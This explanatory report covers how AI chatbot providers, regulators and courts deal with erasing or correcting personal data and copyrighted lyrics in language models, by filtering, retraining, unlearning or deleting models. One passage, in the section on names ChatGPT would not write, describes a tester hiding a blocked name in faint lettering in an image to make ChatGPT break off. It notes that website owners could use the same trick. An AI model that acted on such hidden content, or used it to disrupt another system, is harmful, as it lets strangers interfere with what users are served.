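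The same difficulty arises when a request comes after training. Before training, a developer can choose to filter out information on how to enhance a virus, or put it in a module, but it cannot know which people will later ask it to delete their data or which publishers will win a court case. GRAM would not help either, because deleting a module removes everything in it, and no developer could build a separate module for every person mentioned on the internet. The developer must instead choose between retraining, unlearning and suppression. People usually make these requests only after a chatbot has revealed something about their lives, to them or to someone else.

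## Erasure requests: how chatbot providers handle personal data

Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten, lets people require a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, true or false, so it includes a criminal record that a chatbot invents for someone.

A person can demand erasure when the company no longer needs the data, when it has used the data unlawfully, or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. People can also object to the use of their data, and the company must then stop using it and erase it unless it has an overriding reason to continue. Objection is the most useful route against a chatbot provider, because developers do not ask everyone named on the internet for consent before training. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation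 models are developed*, the company relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that comes with a right to object.

Companies can refuse an erasure request when freedom of expression, a legal duty or certain public interests require them to keep the data. For example, a minister could not use Article 17 to remove an accurate account of a corruption trial.

Article 16 adds a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 5 requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. Under Article 12, a company has one month to tell the person what it has done or why it refuses, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. A company can delete a database record within a month, but retraining a frontier model usually takes longer.

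The GDPR doesn't define erasure or mention trained models, so companies, campaigners and regulators disagree about what a developer must do to a model already trained on someone's data.

### Three places where the data may sit

Account records, such as a user's name, payment details and saved chats, are easy to erase because the company can find them under the user's account. In its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats and accounts within 30 days, with exceptions for security, abuse and legal duties. If a user lets OpenAI train on their chats, deleting a chat doesn't remove any copy that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

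Training datasets are harder to search because they are not organised by person. Anthropic tells people who make requests that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find data about them. Searching for a common name would return documents about many people, and would miss a page that refers to the person only as "the mayor's sister".

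Even a successful deletion from the dataset affects only models trained afterwards. It is still useful, because every new model could learn from a page about someone that stays in the dataset. Anthropic notes that it may reuse the same training material for newer versions of its models.

The third place is the model's weights, where engineers can't look up a person's record and delete it. A company would need machine unlearning only here, and the main dispute is whether the GDPR applies to the weights.

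### A wrong birth date

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed the best-known complaint about personal data in a chatbot. It told Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Noyb didn't name the person in the complaint, but Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded the group, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to tell him what data it held about him and where that data came from. OpenAI's reply is public only through noyb's account. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could not correct the data. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb says OpenAI also disclosed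 nothing about the data it processed or its sources.

The block OpenAI described is an output filter, which is poorly suited to Schrems's request because he wanted one fact corrected, not to be removed from ChatGPT. A more precise filter might look for his name near a date, but it could also block the dates of two famous European court judgments that bear his name, from 2015 and 2020.

It is less clear that unlearning would have worked better. The forget set would need to contain the documents that taught the model the wrong date, and there may have been none. noyb argues that ChatGPT lacked the information and made up an answer. Removing every document about Schrems could leave the model with less information about him and just as likely to guess. The appropriate remedy is to train the model to give the right date or to reply that it doesn't know. Researchers had already published methods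 for overwriting single facts in a model, so OpenAI may have meant that it had no method reliable enough for ChatGPT.

noyb didn't ask for unlearning or retraining. It asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to make the company answer the request for access, to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine. It left OpenAI to work out the technical remedy.

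The authority first tried to broker a settlement, according to the case history in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. OpenAI then sent Schrems a reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete. In September 2024 the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads the case, and OpenAI's is in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In late October 2026, two and a half years after the complaint, noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending.

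Like Schrems, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik got little from a request for access. He brought a separate GDPR complaint against OpenAI, objecting that he could not find out who was receiving text about him from ChatGPT. Without that information, a person cannot tell how far a false answer has spread, or which answers to ask OpenAI to stop giving.

### An invented murder

The second noyb complaint did ask for a change to the model. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were fictitious, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

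In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority. In the excerpts of the complaint published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model. It cites Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets authorities order a company to make its data processing comply with the law. noyb also suggested a fine.

To train a model not to accuse Arve Hjalmar Holmen of a crime, an engineer could write many versions of the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The engineer would pair each with a preferred answer, such as "I have no reliable information about this person", and a rejected one that makes the accusation. Preference training of the kind Amazon used for Nova would then make the preferred answers more probable. This would count as approximate unlearning in the broad sense, but the model might still repeat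 the accusation if asked in another language or about a man from his town with three sons. The training might also make the model more reluctant to answer questions about other Norwegians, so the engineer would need a retain set of accurate answers about them.

By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had added web search for questions about people, so the model could answer from retrieved pages. noyb argues that the false information may still be inside the system, and that the GDPR requires a company to keep its internal data accurate as well as the data it shows to users. It says Holmen cannot be sure the false output will not return unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

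That argument sets a higher standard than the complaint does, since fine-tuning would not give Holmen certainty either. It also overstates what retraining could achieve, because a model retrained without any pages about Holmen could still invent a story about him. Retraining is a better remedy for the true details, such as his home town, if the model learned them from web pages.

The Irish authority had taken over this complaint too by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026. Neither case has yet led to a ruling on whether a developer must change a model's weights to correct or erase the information it generates about one person.

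### One request through OpenAI's form

OpenAI now has a procedure for such complaints, described in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. When the company introduced a removal form, The Decoder judged that the form could limit the damage from false answers but would not solve the underlying problem.

Suppose ChatGPT tells people that a dentist lost her licence in 2015, although a court cleared her a year later. Her request would go through four stages:

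1. She opens OpenAI's Privacy Portal and selects the option to remove personal data from ChatGPT responses. She doesn't need a ChatGPT account.
2. She lists the details that appear, links to the chats that contain them, explains why they are wrong, and proves her identity.
3. OpenAI weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. The court ruling helps her, because OpenAI gives weight to authoritative sources and to signs that information is out of date. Her profession may count against her, since patients have an interest in a dentist's record. OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts itself, so she has to supply the evidence.
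4. OpenAI accepts or declines the request. If it declines, she can complain to her data protection authority.

If OpenAI accepts the request, it promises to prevent the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but it doesn't say how. It could add an output filter, train the model to avoid the subject, or instruct the model to avoid it at the start of each conversation. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to changing the weights or removing the dentist's data from the training set, though it doesn't rule out either. In its European policy, OpenAI says only that it will consider requests to correct false statements in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

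A promise about ChatGPT's answers also covers information it finds by searching the web, which unlearning could not cover. If a news site still reports the dentist's old suspension, a filter on the finished answer could catch the claim even when ChatGPT found it on that site.

The promise is also limited to ChatGPT. Many companies build their own products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether a successful request protects the dentist in those products.

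OpenAI also takes precautions before anyone complains. It leaves out websites that collect personal information, filters personal data from the rest of the training material, and removes duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. It also trains its models to decline requests for private information about individuals. If someone's data gets past the filters, this refusal training may still keep their private details out of answers, but it leaves those details in the weights.

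### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered by accident that a crude output filter prevented ChatGPT from writing the name "David Mayer". ChatGPT would start an answer, reach the name, and stop with an error message. Users then looked for other names that had the same effect and found several, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

Some of these people had good reason to want ChatGPT to stop discussing them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose it. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it restored the name. It did not publicly explain why each of the other names was on the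 list.

The way the answers broke off suggests that software outside the model stopped them. A model trained to avoid a name would normally have declined or changed the subject, but this one was cut off after it began to write the name. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API could still get the names, so the names had not been removed from the models.

Because the filter matched only the text of a name, it treated everyone called David Mayer alike. If one person makes a successful request, a filter of this kind also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name. It blocks harmless and accurate answers too, the drawback OpenAI had reportedly described to Schrems seven months earlier.

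The filter also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT. One tester hid the name David Mayer in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT broke off when it tried to describe the picture. A website owner could have used the same trick to stop ChatGPT from summarising a page. Users could also work out who was on the list by trying names one after another, so the filter drew attention to people who may have wanted to avoid it.

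### What other providers promise

Other large providers make similar commitments and are also vague about the weights. Anthropic says it will make a "reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but warns that this may not always be possible because language models are complex. It asks people to send the prompt and a screenshot of the answer, and judges each case individually. It doesn't say whether a correction would involve a filter, further training or something else.

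Mistral AI, a French developer, is the most candid about the difficulty. Its *Privacy Policy*, in the version that took effect in November 2025, warns that people's rights "have technical limitations" when a request concerns the training of its models. Mistral AI's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?* describes erasure as deleting an account and the personal data that Mistral stores, and warns users that they cannot get the data back. This warning suggests that erasure covers chats and account details but not model weights, because knowledge deleted from weights can return after a little further training.

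In 2025, Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps let Europeans object to the use of their data and ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. The notice didn't describe how Google would carry out these requests. Users could also turn off a setting to keep future chats out of training, but if a human reviewer had already read a chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years after the user deleted the original.

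Meta's main commitment is to apply people's objections to future training. In 2025 it began training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and gave them a form for objecting. It did not apply objections to training it had already done, and warned that it might still learn about people from posts and photographs that others shared. A separate form, for information from outside Meta's services, asked for a prompt and evidence that a Meta AI product had revealed the person's data. noyb has challenged the training itself, and lists six of its eleven AI complaints against Meta as lost and five as pending.

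| Provider | Change the weights? | Block or correct answers? | Exclude data from later training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | No promise | Promises to block if it accepts the request | Users can opt out for their own chats; others can object |
| Anthropic (2026) | No promise | Reasonable effort to correct, case by case | Users have a setting for their own chats; others can object |
| Google (2025) | No promise | Accepts requests for correction | Users can turn off a setting for future chats |
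| Meta (2025) | No promise | Reviews requests with evidence of an answer | Promises this for objections it accepts |
| Mistral AI (2025) | No promise; warns of technical limits | No specific promise | Users can opt out for their own chats |

None of the five providers states that it never uses unlearning for these requests, so none meets the standard for stated non-use. OpenAI's reply to Schrems comes closest, but it is reported second-hand, dates from 2024, and concerns correction rather than erasure.

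The opt-outs in the last column mostly keep a user's future conversations out of training. Holmen could have opted out and still received the same answer, because the details about him probably came from other sources.

### Apertus and the downloadable filter

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot block answers on other people's computers. Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of open-weight models, in September 2025. People can send deletion requests to the developers, who intend to collect them in an output filter that anyone running Apertus would download and apply to the model's answers. In the model card, the developers advise downloading a new copy every six months. No filter was available at release, according to the card.

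The plan resembles an existing duty for ordinary data. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases someone's data to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Apertus developers cannot know everyone who has downloaded the model, so they ask users to check for updates.

The filter protects people only if those users install it and keep it updated. A hospital might install every update, while someone looking for information about a former partner would leave the filter out. Even when a user installs every update, a person could wait up to six months after the developers accept their request before the filter blocks their data.

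If the filter file contains names in plain text, everyone who downloads it can see who wanted to be forgotten. The developers could instead publish a hash of each name, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the name but hard to reverse. A user could still compute the hash of a neighbour's name and check whether it was on the list.

Apertus's developers also tried to reduce the need for deletion requests. They removed some kinds of personal information from the training data and left randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. Leaving out tokens makes the model less likely to memorise text word for word, because it is never trained to predict a passage in full. The plan doesn't involve unlearning, since these measures come before or during training and the filter works outside the model.

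### What regulators think a model contains

The law requires a company to erase personal data from a model only if the model contains personal data. European regulators have taken different positions on whether language models contain such data.

In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, published the position most favourable to developers, arguing in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer carry information about a particular person. The authority accepts that a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data, but doubts this proves that the model stores the data. It also argues that extracting the data may take unreasonable effort.

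On this view, people can demand that a company erase or correct a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no right to make it unlearn anything. A company could therefore satisfy Holmen with a filter. The paper also concludes that using personal data unlawfully in training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

OpenAI's help page makes a similar technical point, saying that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". But a model can reproduce text without storing a copy of it. In 2020, for example, researchers got GPT-2 to output a real person's name, email address and phone number. The Hamburg argument is stronger for a person mentioned once on an obscure page than for someone whose details appear on hundreds of sites.

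The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected a general rule in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024 holds that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if two risks are insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
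- that someone could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by asking the model questions.

The standard is hard to meet for a popular chatbot. If a model reveals a woman's address once in every 10,000 questions about her town, it will reveal the address about 100 times in a million such questions. Releasing a model's weights makes the standard harder to meet, because anyone can then inspect them and try extraction methods that a company could block on its own servers.

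The GDPR doesn't apply to the weights of a model that passes, so there is nothing in them to erase. If a model fails, the right to erasure can extend to its weights, and filtering its answers may not be enough. The Opinion mentions unlearning as one of the extra safeguards that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests, but doesn't make it compulsory, even for a model that fails. People could report that a model has memorised their data, and the developer could then assess whether an unlearning technique would solve the problem. Under the Opinion, authorities may also order a company to delete a whole model if it was trained unlawfully.

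The Irish authority, which had asked the Board for the Opinion, now leads the handling of both noyb complaints against OpenAI. It could decide them by ruling only on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, without settling whether the GPT models' weights contain personal data. A ruling that they do would put much more pressure on developers to find a working method of unlearning.

France's regulator, the CNIL, has given the most practical advice. Its guidance of February 2025 starts from the Board's test and sets out what to do when a model contains personal data. If the developer still has the training data, it should consider removing the person's data and retraining the model. The developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, and should then get users of the old model to move to the new version.

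The CNIL accepts that retraining may be disproportionate, in which case a developer can use output filters if they are effective and robust. It prefers general rules, such as automatically masking phone numbers or private individuals' names, to a list of people who have complained. The David Mayer episode illustrates why. A general rule protects people who never made a request and doesn't single out those who did.

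This guidance makes unlearning less urgent for companies. A developer can meet its duty with a filter if it shows that retraining would be disproportionate, which is easy to argue because retraining a large model is expensive. If someone developed a reliable, inexpensive way to remove data from a model's weights, a developer would find it harder to argue that a filter was the best it could reasonably do.

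### A proposal that would favour filters

The EU may soon change the rules behind this guidance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI with personal data, provided they have safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

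Another provision would require developers to remove especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, if they found that it had unintentionally ended up in a training set or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead leave the data in place but would have to prevent it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties.

Member states were still negotiating the proposal in September 2026, when noyb's *AI* published a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the talks. According to noyb, the draft would go further than the Commission by presuming that companies' interests in AI outweigh people's right to data protection, including for data people entered online decades ago. noyb campaigns against the proposal and calls it "digital expropriation", so its description is not neutral. The draft could also change before it becomes law.

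If something close to that draft passed, people could rarely demand erasure on the ground that a company had trained on their data unlawfully. They would have to rely on their right to object, and by the time they objected after training, their data would already have influenced the model's weights. Holmen's complaint rests on the GDPR's separate duty of accuracy, which a change to the legal basis for training would not by itself remove.

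## Court and regulator orders to remove data from models

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models, and a German court has forbidden OpenAI to keep the lyrics of nine songs in its models' weights. None of the orders and settlements described here specifies unlearning as the way to comply. The companies that have disclosed what they did either deleted a model and trained another or blocked certain outputs.

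### Deleting the whole model

The most drastic remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses in enforcing consumer protection law. It requires a company that obtained data improperly to delete the data and any models it built with that data.

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also used some of its users' photos to develop face recognition software, which it sold under the name Paravision. It settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete:

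- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings, the lists of numbers it had computed from users' faces, unless the user had agreed to their creation;
- within 90 days, any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement, and could keep only material that the law or a government agency required it to preserve. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC agreed to publish a compliance report due a year later.

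Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. The 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was an exception that did cover algorithms. Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair, compared the new remedy to making a company give up money earned by deceiving customers. If Everalbum had deleted the photos but kept the software, it would have kept most of the photos' value to the company.

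Everalbum could comply with the order and stay in the face recognition business. Paravision said it had already released a new model in September 2020, trained without Ever users' data.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that they had collected personal information from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on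 that data. The settlement is therefore evidence that the FTC was willing to demand the deletion of models, but not that WW had any to delete.

### Why a general-purpose model is a harder case

Deleting Everalbum's models affected one product with one function, and the company had a replacement. A general-purpose language model may support thousands of other companies' products, and may have taken many months and a lot of money to train.

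The phrase "in whole or in part" also has a much larger effect on a language model. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten billion documents and later learns that it obtained 1,000 of them unlawfully. The FTC's wording would require the developer to delete the whole model, even though those documents are 0.00001% of the total. Wilf-Townsend (2025), a legal scholar, argues that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate because it ignores how much the unlawful data contributed.

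Under the Everalbum wording, approximate unlearning would probably not be enough, even if it removed the effect of the 1,000 documents and preserved the rest of the model. The developer would still have a model developed partly with the forbidden data. Retraining from scratch without the documents would comply.

Unlearning is also harder to prove than deletion. An executive can swear that the company deleted a file or a model, but would find it much harder to swear that 1,000 documents no longer affect a model the company still uses.

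A later FTC order was more flexible. It required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete face recordings and the products it had developed from them unless this was technically infeasible, according to IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. A language-model developer might invoke such an exception by arguing that nobody can remove one person's data from the weights. The FTC could reply that deleting the whole model is always feasible, even if expensive.

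The FTC has since become more cautious about AI cases. In 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). The Rytr order did not concern model deletion, but this caution makes the FTC less likely to order a leading American developer to delete a model.

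### Lee Luda, deleted and rebuilt

An early case involving a language model comes from South Korea. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot that spoke like a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed romantic conversations. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda within weeks, after complaints about the chatbot's offensive remarks and the company's use of private chats.

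South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had trained the dialogue model for its chatbot, Luda, on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also put about 100 million sentences from these messages, written by women in their twenties, into a database from which the model chose Luda's replies. Luda could therefore send a stranger a sentence that someone had written to a partner.

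The commission ruled that users had not validly consented to this use and imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time. Scatter Lab had promised in January to destroy both the database and the dialogue model once the investigation ended.

Destroying only the database would have stopped Luda from copying users' sentences into its replies, but the model would still have been shaped by their messages. Scatter Lab gave up both the database and the model, and relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a new model that generated its own replies. The company said it had removed identifying details from the conversations used in training and Luda no longer answered with users' sentences.

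This was replacement rather than unlearning. It was affordable because Luda was a single, fairly small product that the company had already taken offline.

### Song lyrics in OpenAI's weights

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that lyrics a model has memorised count as copies, even if no user ever asks for them.

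To decide whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, the court relied on a simple comparison:

1. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.
2. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the words of a certain song were. They said no web search took place, so the answers had to come from the model.
3. The court compared the answers with the originals. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of five lyrics and recognisable passages from the other four, although it had also invented some lines. The shortest passage that the court examined had 15 words.
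4. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the chatbot's answers. To show how a user can steer a chatbot, it presented a prompt with 13 puzzles, including "6 times 6" and the surname of a German goalkeeper. The solutions, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose lawyers had only needed to ask for the lyrics.

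OpenAI also argued that the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and that nobody can point to a separate record of a particular song. The court accepted that the lyrics were spread across the weights but did not think this mattered, because the model could generate recognisable lyrics. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a song even though compression has discarded some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image in which the information is scattered through the file. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken nearly the opposite view of personal data, arguing that language models do not store any.

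EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has objected. The court held that this exception covers copies made while preparing a training set, but not copies that remain in the finished model. It added that if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. Developers therefore cannot use the lack of a reliable unlearning method as a defence.

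### What the court ordered

The order bans OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its language models, as it had in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers. The first ban corresponds closely to removal and the second to suppression. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and must pay damages.

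GEMA did not ask the court to order OpenAI to destroy the models, and the court did not order it. The court also let OpenAI decide how to comply.

OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply and warned that it might otherwise have to withdraw its service from Germany. The court refused, reasoning that OpenAI had known of the complaint since GEMA's warning letter of November 2024 and had therefore already had the six months it said it needed to train a new model. The court added that OpenAI could buy a licence.

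The judgment is not final. In September 2026, Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each ban if it provides €200,000 as security to help compensate OpenAI should the appeal succeed.

### Whether OpenAI could comply by unlearning

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine output filters, internal rules, licences and retraining. These measures do not all address the same ban.

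An output filter could satisfy the ban on lyrics in answers but not the ban on lyrics in the model, because the court held that a copy can exist even if seeing it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. A good filter would still make a violation harder to prove, since GEMA's evidence came from ChatGPT's answers.

Retraining without the lyrics is the most direct way to meet both bans, but the developer would have to delete more than nine web pages from the training data, because popular lyrics appear on many sites. The order also covers parts of the lyrics, so the developer would have to find and remove quotations in reviews and forum posts too.

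Unlearning could also satisfy the order in principle. OpenAI would only have to make sure that its model no longer contained the songs in a reproducible form. In one respect, this is easier than exact unlearning, which requires the model to match one trained without the songs.

Even that is difficult, because a model can still reproduce a text fairly often after partly unlearning it. Suppose the 15-word passage consists of 20 tokens, and the original model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It would then produce the whole passage in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). If unlearning reduced each probability to 90%, the model would still produce the passage in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 50% per token, it would do so in about one in a million attempts. But an expert with access to the weights might still recover the passage with an unusual prompt or a little further training,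 and it is unclear how the court would treat a copy that could be recovered only through further training.

According to LG München I, OpenAI argued that it could not undo training and that "unlearning" particular content was not possible in the current state of research. This implies that OpenAI had not unlearned the lyrics, and the company came closer here to saying that it does not use unlearning than in anything it has published about erasure requests. However, OpenAI had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it was also arguing that a ban would be disproportionate.

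In the same proceedings, OpenAI said it repeatedly adjusts its models' weights after training to prevent unwanted outputs, including text that resembles the training data. Some of those adjustments might count as approximate unlearning under a broad definition, but OpenAI evidently did not regard them as unlearning. It also conceded they could not prevent every reproduction.

OpenAI could also avoid part of the order without changing any weights. Hogan Lovells summarises the ban as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, where OpenAI had one of its server locations. Moving the models abroad might therefore end the copying in Germany, and a filter might block the prohibited answers. A licence from GEMA would make both steps unnecessary.

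Ordinary product changes may also take the affected models out of use before the order does. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany before the judgment, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The ban could still apply to newer models, because the court expected OpenAI to work out for itself which similar conduct it covers. Neither the judgment nor Hogan Lovells' tracker records any change that OpenAI made to comply.

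### The same court and a music generator

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose AI system generates songs. The order (LG München I, 2026) refers to the weights even more directly, forbidding Suno from storing in Germany five songs and the chorus of a sixth "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in its model.

The court also barred Suno from making the songs available in Germany by offering such a model, or an application that uses one, and from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model. Moving its servers would therefore not be enough for Suno to comply.

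GEMA's staff had given Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but not the melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and submitted the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. Suno cited its safeguards against infringement. GEMA replied that Suno had added these safeguards only after the lawsuit began, and that they blocked copied outputs without addressing what the model had memorised.

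Warner Music had already settled its own lawsuit against Suno in November 2025. The companies announced that Suno would launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Like Scatter Lab, Suno planned to replace its models rather than remove data from them.

Courts elsewhere may not follow the Munich court. The Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, in a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A court that takes this view would find no copy in the weights to order removed.

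### Pirated books and the models trained on them

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest copyright settlement with an AI developer, requires the removal of files but no changes to trained models. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and using books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, meaning that American copyright law allowed it without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use.

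Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle. It must also destroy the original files it downloaded from the pirate libraries, within 30 days of final judgment according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Courthouse News Service. A federal judge began reviewing the settlement for final approval in May 2026.

The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any Claude model, or to apply unlearning to one, because after the fair use ruling Anthropic faced liability for how it had acquired and kept the books, not for training Claude on them. The plaintiffs also had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies.

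The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a blog at an Indian law school, warns that such remedies can be "formally compliant yet substantively ineffective". Destroying the files keeps those copies out of future training but leaves existing models unchanged. Authors were compensated for piracy, but no book's influence was removed from Claude.

### An agreement to keep guardrails

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, partly because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025, a federal judge approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing guardrails against copyrighted lyrics and apply similar ones to new models and products. If the publishers find that the guardrails failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond.

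Anthropic made a court-approved commitment to suppress the lyrics in Claude's output, which it can do without changing the model's weights. The commitment also carries over to later models, whereas a developer that unlearned the lyrics from one model would have to keep them out of the next one too.

The publishers had also asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued, but she refused in March 2025. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Anthropic's guardrails would address lyrics in Claude's answers but not any lyrics memorised in the model.

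### Unlearning as a legal remedy

The law firm Farella Braun + Martel writes in *Machine Unlearning – A Potential Option for Remedy?* that unlearning as a remedy "has not yet appeared in legal opinions", but expects that courts could adopt it if it becomes affordable and practical. The first Munich judgment mentions unlearning only in summarizing OpenAI's argument that it cannot be done. The operative orders in both Munich cases specify a result rather than a method, so a developer with a reliable unlearning method could use it without a court naming it.

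The table separates what each order or agreement covers. The entry for Scatter Lab records what the company itself promised to destroy.

| Authority and case | Data | Outputs | Weights | Method of compliance disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, Everalbum (2021) | Delete photos and face embeddings | Not covered | Delete every model developed with users' biometric data | Deletion, with sworn statements; the company said it already had a replacement model |
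| South Korean privacy regulator, Scatter Lab (2021) | Destroy the database of replies | Replies no longer taken from users' messages | Destroy the dialogue model | New model, trained on chats without identifying details |
| FTC, WW and Kurbo (2022) | Delete children's data | Not covered | Delete any model developed with the data | None; the FTC did not allege that a model existed |
| US federal court, music publishers v Anthropic (2025 agreement) | Not covered | Limit copyrighted lyrics | Not covered | Guardrails on current and future models |
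| US federal court, Bartz v Anthropic (2025 settlement) | Destroy pirated files | Not covered | Not covered | Destruction of files, due after final judgment |
| Munich Regional Court, GEMA v OpenAI (2025, under appeal) | No deletion ordered | Stop reproducing nine lyrics | Stop reproducing the lyrics in models | None |
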